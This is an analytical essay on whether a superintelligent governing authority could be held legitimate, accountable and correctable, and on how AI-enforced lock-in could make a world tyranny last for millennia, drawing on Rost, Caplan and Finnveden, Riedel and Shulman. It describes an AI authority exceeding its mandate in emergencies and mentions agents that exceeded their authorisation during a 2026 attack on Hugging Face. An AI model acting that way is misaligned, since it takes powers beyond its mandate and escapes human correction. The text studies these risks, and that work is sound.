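*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines that question under fairly favourable assumptions. Rost imagines a superintelligence that at least tries to do its job and is not a world government. Its constitution limits it to a particular task, such as checking that states comply with a treaty, and national and local governments keep all other powers. People can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs their periodic approval to continue.

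Rost puts this arrangement through six tests that people commonly apply to unelected bodies, after trying each test on an existing institution.

| Test | Question | Existing comparison | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new political theory |
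| Accountability | Can someone make it explain itself and impose consequences? | Central banks | Fails at present, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
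| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Would everything else keep working if it failed? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Four of these failures, those in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, are structural. They come from the difference in ability and would remain no matter how engineers built the system.

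Under the legitimacy test, a difference in ability matters because it can make a ruler's reasoning impossible to check. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial program that estimated how likely an offender was to commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limits. Nobody in court could see how the program worked, because its developer kept that secret. The developer could have disclosed it, but a superintelligence might reason in ways that nobody could follow even with full access. Being right would not be enough to make its rule legitimate either, because an expert's superior knowledge does not give the expert a right to command.

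People could judge the AI by its results instead, as they judge a doctor whose reasoning they don't understand. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but he points out that a superintelligence would change the world in ways that make it hard to know what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures people use to judge it.

He may be too pessimistic about some tasks, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could never have written a mathematical proof can follow it line by line, and inspectors can confirm that a missile is where the AI said it was. But people have no similar way to check a decision to start a debt crisis or forgive the debt.

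Losing the ability to judge the AI would also damage several safeguards at once. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer questions in parliament, and a government can still replace the bank's head. Overseers who could not understand a superintelligence's decisions would also struggle to question it, decide whether it deserved punishment or contest what it did.

Other failures are more familiar, and better institutions might repair them. An authority that performed well would tend to gain powers. Legislatures might give it more tasks one at a time, and it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and get approval afterwards. The boundaries of its task would also be vague. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundaries.

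The European Union offers a modest precedent for checking a central authority through formal objections. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a law the European Commission had proposed on the right to strike. The Commission was free to ignore them. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the law lacked political support among governments. A superintelligence could be just as free to ignore a formal objection.

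Rost suggests having several AI systems with different goals check one another, so that a single failure would not bring down the whole arrangement. This would also help prevent domination, as long as the systems did not collude.

One could object that the tests were bound to produce this result, because they come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge those who govern them, and Rost applies them to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions and distinguish failures that engineers or lawyers might repair from those they could not. That is a fair defence of using the tests to sort problems. Using them to reject a proposal sets a stricter standard, because Rost treats failure on any one test as enough, and he accepts that no existing body passes all six perfectly.

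### Unchecked power, harmful rule and totalitarian rule

Writers on this subject use words such as "dictatorship", "slavery" and "totalitarianism" to mean different things. A ruler has unchecked power if nobody can stop or remove him. His rule is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be. It is totalitarian if he tries to control nearly every part of life, including what people say, read and believe, and allows no independent organisations.

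Unchecked power, harmful rule and totalitarian control do not always occur together. Frederick the Great had largely unchecked power within Prussia but let his subjects worship as they liked. Elected American governments enforced racial segregation for decades, even though courts and voters could check them. Stalin's rule was unchecked, harmful and totalitarian.

Most arguments about a world ruler show only that the ruler's power would be unchecked. The story of the DARPA official explains why nobody could stop him, but its supporters call the outcome totalitarian without showing that he would want to control people's private lives. Sparrow's argument is explicitly about a ruler who does no harm. The structural failures Rost describes would remain even if the AI were trying to do its job well.

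An argument that the rule would be harmful also needs a claim about the ruler's motives. A fairly good one for human rulers is that people who seize power illegally are more likely than average to be ruthless, and have reason to fear anyone who might do the same to them. An elected government that gained control of the world by winning a race would be less worrying at first, though its later leaders might be worse.

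In Thompson's model, the AI taxes people instead of ruining them out of self-interest. Self-interest could moderate a human autocrat in the same way, but only while the ruler needed what people produced.

Totalitarian rule requires a ruler who wants that much control and can get it. AI would make such control much cheaper, since machines could read every message and listen to every conversation, which would otherwise require employing millions of informers. Even a well-meaning ruler might want that control. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) describes a body of work according to which small errors could permanently ruin the future, so radical action might be needed to prevent them. A ruler who believed this might begin by watching only people who could build a rival superintelligence. But if research became cheap enough for anyone to do at home, he would have to watch everyone, and he could then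 punish other kinds of disobedience too.

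## How long could a world tyranny last?

Even a government that could watch everyone might lose power. North Korea's regime, which dates from 1948, has lasted longer than any other totalitarian regime. The Soviet communists held power for 74 years and the Nazis for 12. A world tyranny could last much longer only if it avoided what ended earlier totalitarian regimes.

### What has ended tyrannies

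Some tyrannies have ended soon after the tyrant died. Spain held free elections within two years of General Franco's death in 1975. A disputed succession can also break up the state. When the Mongol ruler Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought a civil war over the throne, and the largest land empire in history split into separate khanates.

Other rulers have lost the support of the people who protected them. In 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, which dated from a coup in 1926. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during a popular revolt, and soldiers shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, within days. Economic failure can contribute to such a loss of support. Suharto had ruled Indonesia for about three decades when its currency collapsed in 1997, and he resigned the following May amid riots.

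Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia. Freer countries can also undermine a tyranny without attacking it, because its subjects can see that people elsewhere live better and may try to join them. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans crossed it to reach the West. The Berlin Wall opened two months later.

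### How long regimes and states have lasted

In 2014 the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. About half of the regime changes they recorded replaced one autocracy with another, so people can live under tyranny for much longer than any one regime lasts. Geddes had found in 1999 that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. If a single-party regime is equally likely to fall in any year, an average of 23 years means an annual risk of about 4 per cent.

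A ruler's death ends a regime less often than the Spanish case suggests. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But a surviving regime can become much less brutal. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death, although the same party has governed China since 1949.

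States usually outlive their regimes. Samuel Arbesman found in 2011 that 41 ancient empires had lasted about 220 years on average, and that their lifespans fit a constant yearly risk of ending. At that risk, an empire has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries, then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible reasons for the rise. Neither study found that states become safer with age, as a permanent tyranny would have to.

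### Kant's universal monarchy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a world of quarrelling states was better than one power that had absorbed all the others. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of goodness in its subjects, and collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free republics.

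Kant's reasoning made sense when orders travelled by horse and ship. A governor on a distant frontier had to decide most things himself and could turn his province into a power base. An Lushan, for example, commanded frontier armies before he rebelled against the Tang emperor. Distance matters much less now, and China already governs nearly a fifth of the world's people from one capital. AI officials who all received the same instructions at once would reduce the problem further. But Kant also claimed that such a government would be despotic, and that claim does not depend on distance. If he was right, better technology would remove the weakness he expected to bring the despotism down.

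### Caplan's warning

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. He thought their survival depended mainly on succession, since new leaders had often relaxed the system they inherited. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), he wrote that a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, later wrote that his travels in Western Europe in the 1970s had shaken his belief that the Soviet system was superior. North Korea has managed two successions while keeping out most outside influence, but it has stayed poor.

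A totalitarian world government could isolate its subjects and let technology stagnate without falling behind a rival. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that there would be no foreign government to overthrow it. Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that unhappy subjects would have nowhere to emigrate. Caplan expected technology to help such a government last, through better surveillance, longer lives for rulers and perhaps ways of engineering people's behaviour. He warned that fear of other catastrophes might lead countries to unite, and that their union could prove more dangerous than those catastrophes.

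Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He acknowledged on Econlib (2008) that this involved guesswork. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, a 5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk of collapse of only about 0.3 per cent. If the chance of its emerging were one in five, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.14 per cent. Single-party regimes have had a yearly risk of about 4 per cent, so Caplan must have expected world rule and new technology to cut the risk more than tenfold.

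An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considered his figure much too high, because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be truly perpetual. That objection is weak, since his estimate concerned a thousand years, not perpetuity. The current profile covers regimes that last for many millennia or for ever, and puts the chance below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

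### How AI could preserve a regime

Caplan was thinking mainly of human rulers with better tools. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider rule by AI. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The AI would have to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it would not have to be superintelligent.

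The first step is to record the goals in enough detail. A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about cases its authors never considered. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind that understood the goals, perhaps even a digital copy of the founder's brain. Whenever a hard case arose, it could start a fresh copy and ask for a ruling. The stored mind would not have aged or changed its opinions.

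The second step is to protect the record. Computers can repair damaged data by keeping several copies and restoring each piece to whatever most of them contain. If each copy of a piece independently has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. Regular checks would stop errors from building up, and keeping copies on different continents would protect the record from any local fire or earthquake.

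Loyal AI would take over the work a regime now needs people to do, from guarding the ruler to running power stations, ending the danger of coups and strikes. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably loyal, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime without rivals would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. It could use AI no more capable than people, ban anything more capable, and test its systems for as long as it liked.

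Loyal AIs might still change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could regularly reset each AI to a previously tested state. For important decisions, the regime could start many fresh copies, brief them in different ways and follow the majority. If a particular argument tended to change the AIs' goals, the regime could keep them from hearing it, or even end philosophy altogether.

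Lastly, the regime would have to watch for enemies. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, an AI watcher for each of the world's 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or around six times world output. But if the price fell tenfold every decade, which is near the low end of the historical range that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the annual cost would be about $7 trillion after 20 years. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The regime would mainly have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might not need to censor people, since their discontent could not threaten it.

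Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that a regime could store its goals and defeat its opponents than that it could make AI loyal and keep it loyal. They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do that by stagnating completely. They describe what would be possible if most of the world's economic and military power supported such a regime, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

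### What could still bring it down

World rule would remove some of the usual causes of collapse, and loyal AI would remove or weaken others.

| Cause of collapse | Effect of world rule and loyal AI | What could bring the danger back |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's death and disputed succession | Gone, if an AI takes over | The ruler leaves power to human heirs |
| Coup | Gone, if AIs replace soldiers and officials | Someone gives the AIs a secret loyalty |
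| Popular revolt | Much weaker, since the regime does not need its subjects | Rebels get weapons that can do worldwide damage |
| Economic failure | Weaker, since the regime does not depend on taxes or human workers | Power stations or chip factories fail |
| Foreign defeat | Gone, because there are no foreign states | The regime splits, or people settle beyond its reach |
| Example of freer societies | Weaker, because none exists | People remember or read about the past |

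Succession may matter less than Caplan thought, at least for how long dictators stay in office. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most lose office for other reasons first. An ageless ruler would therefore gain little unless AI also protected him from coups and revolts.

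Loyal AI would not stop the people it was loyal to from quarrelling. Five officials who shared control could fall out, divide the machines between them and fight. The AIs could also fail together. If there is a 1 per cent chance that every copy has the same hidden fault, a vote among any number of copies cannot bring the risk of a wrong decision below 1 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

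Error correction would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. Suppose a founder ordered the AI to keep his family in power but forgot to say what it should do if the family died out. If it did, the regime might break down, or it might continue forever in a form that nobody, including the founder, had wanted.

Natural disasters would be a smaller threat to machines than to people. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption could darken the sky for years and kill the plants that people eat, but machines could run on nuclear power. Toby Ord estimates the risk that natural causes will permanently ruin humanity's future at about one in 10,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues expect the risk to an AI civilisation to be lower.

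The tyranny could end without a collapse if the ruler changed his mind. He has a good reason not to make his goals permanent, since he may later want to change them. While he lives, or while the AI consults a copy of his mind that can still learn, an argument or remorse might sway him. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could never alter.

A world dictator would not have to decide at the start to make his regime last for centuries. AI might speed up wars and political upheavals so much that he would need an unusually stable regime just to stay in power for his own lifetime. Once he had built the surveillance and the loyal AI, keeping the regime going for another century might take few extra resources. He could grow more certain of his views over time and allow fewer and fewer changes, without ever choosing a moment to lock everything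 in.

### The arithmetic of lasting for ever

If a regime has the same risk p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − p)^t

If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, it has an even chance of lasting 693 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. But any constant risk, however small, means that the regime will fall eventually.

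A regime has a chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk of collapse declines fast enough. The exact condition is that the risks for all future years add up to a finite total and no single year's risk is 100 per cent. For example, if the risk starts at 2 per cent a year and halves smoothly every 20 years, the total is 0.02 × 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.58, and the chance that the regime never collapses is e^(−0.58), or about 56 per cent.

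A slower decline gives a very different result. Suppose the yearly risk after t years is 1/(50 + t). This also starts at 2 per cent, and falls to 1 per cent after 50 years. But the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so the chance of lasting t years, which is 50/(50 + t), shrinks towards zero. The table compares these cases with one in which the risk halves every 20 years but there is also a constant risk of one in a million a year.

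| Yearly risk, starting at about 2% | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 13% | Almost nil | Almost nil | 0 |
| Falls slowly, as 1/(50 + t) | 33% | 5% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Halves every 20 years | 57% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Halves every 20 years, plus one in a million | 57% | 56% | 21% | 0 |

The dispute is therefore over whether the regime's risk of collapse would keep falling. One reason to expect this, given by Finnveden and colleagues, is that a regime could learn from every failed plot and every fault it found. The premodern states in Scheffer's study showed no such improvement, but they depended on people who grew old, competed for power and exhausted their land.

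Some risk would probably remain, since no regime can prepare for dangers it has not thought of. This makes a tyranny that never ends very unlikely, but one could still last a very long time. If the only risk were one in a million a year, which is about Ord's estimate of the natural risk, the tyranny would have a half-life of nearly 700,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed.

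When the yearly risk that a tyranny will fall is uncertain, it is more likely to last a very long time than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a new regime has a 2 per cent risk of falling each year, and a 10 per cent chance that AI has cut that risk to one in 100,000. The regime then has about a 10 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the possibility that AI has cut the risk. If it instead faced the average risk of about 1.8 per cent every year, lasting that long would be almost impossible. If the regime survived its first 200 years, the chance that AI had cut its risk would rise to about 86 per cent.

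### Whether anyone can forecast this

Nobody has a record of successful forecasts over thousands of years, let alone millions. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his case "pretty hand-wavy", partly because no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied some of that detail, but the best-tested part of its argument is digital storage, which was always the easiest part. Nobody has kept an AI system loyal to one set of goals for even 20 years while it learned and acted in the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exceeded their authorisation within days, although nobody had designed them for the loyalty a lasting regime would need.

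The historical record is no better a guide, because every regime in it needed human supporters. Tyrannies have fallen for reasons that AI might remove, and there is no record of how a regime without those weaknesses would fare. Ord adds that technology also helps rebels, for example by letting them send encrypted messages. This is most likely to matter early on, while the regime still needs some people's cooperation and is not yet secure.

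The harm a tyranny does also depends on what it leaves behind, as well as how long it lasts. Ord calls a tyranny a dark age, however long it lasts, if people still have all their chances of a good future once it ends. It would be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of those chances, even if it eventually fell. A regime that ruled for 500 years and left its weapons freely available might do more lasting damage than one that ruled for 2,000 and left its subjects able to govern themselves.

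The same methods could protect good institutions. An AI could guarantee regular elections, basic rights or a ban on certain weapons, and leave everything else open to voting and debate. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability of this kind may be necessary to keep a tyranny from becoming permanent. If the world had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling under a regime it could never escape, the chance over a thousand years would be 63 per cent, so people who wanted to stay free would need a lasting way to lower the yearly risk. But an AI strong enough to guarantee elections would also be strong enough to rule, as would one that held states to a treaty.
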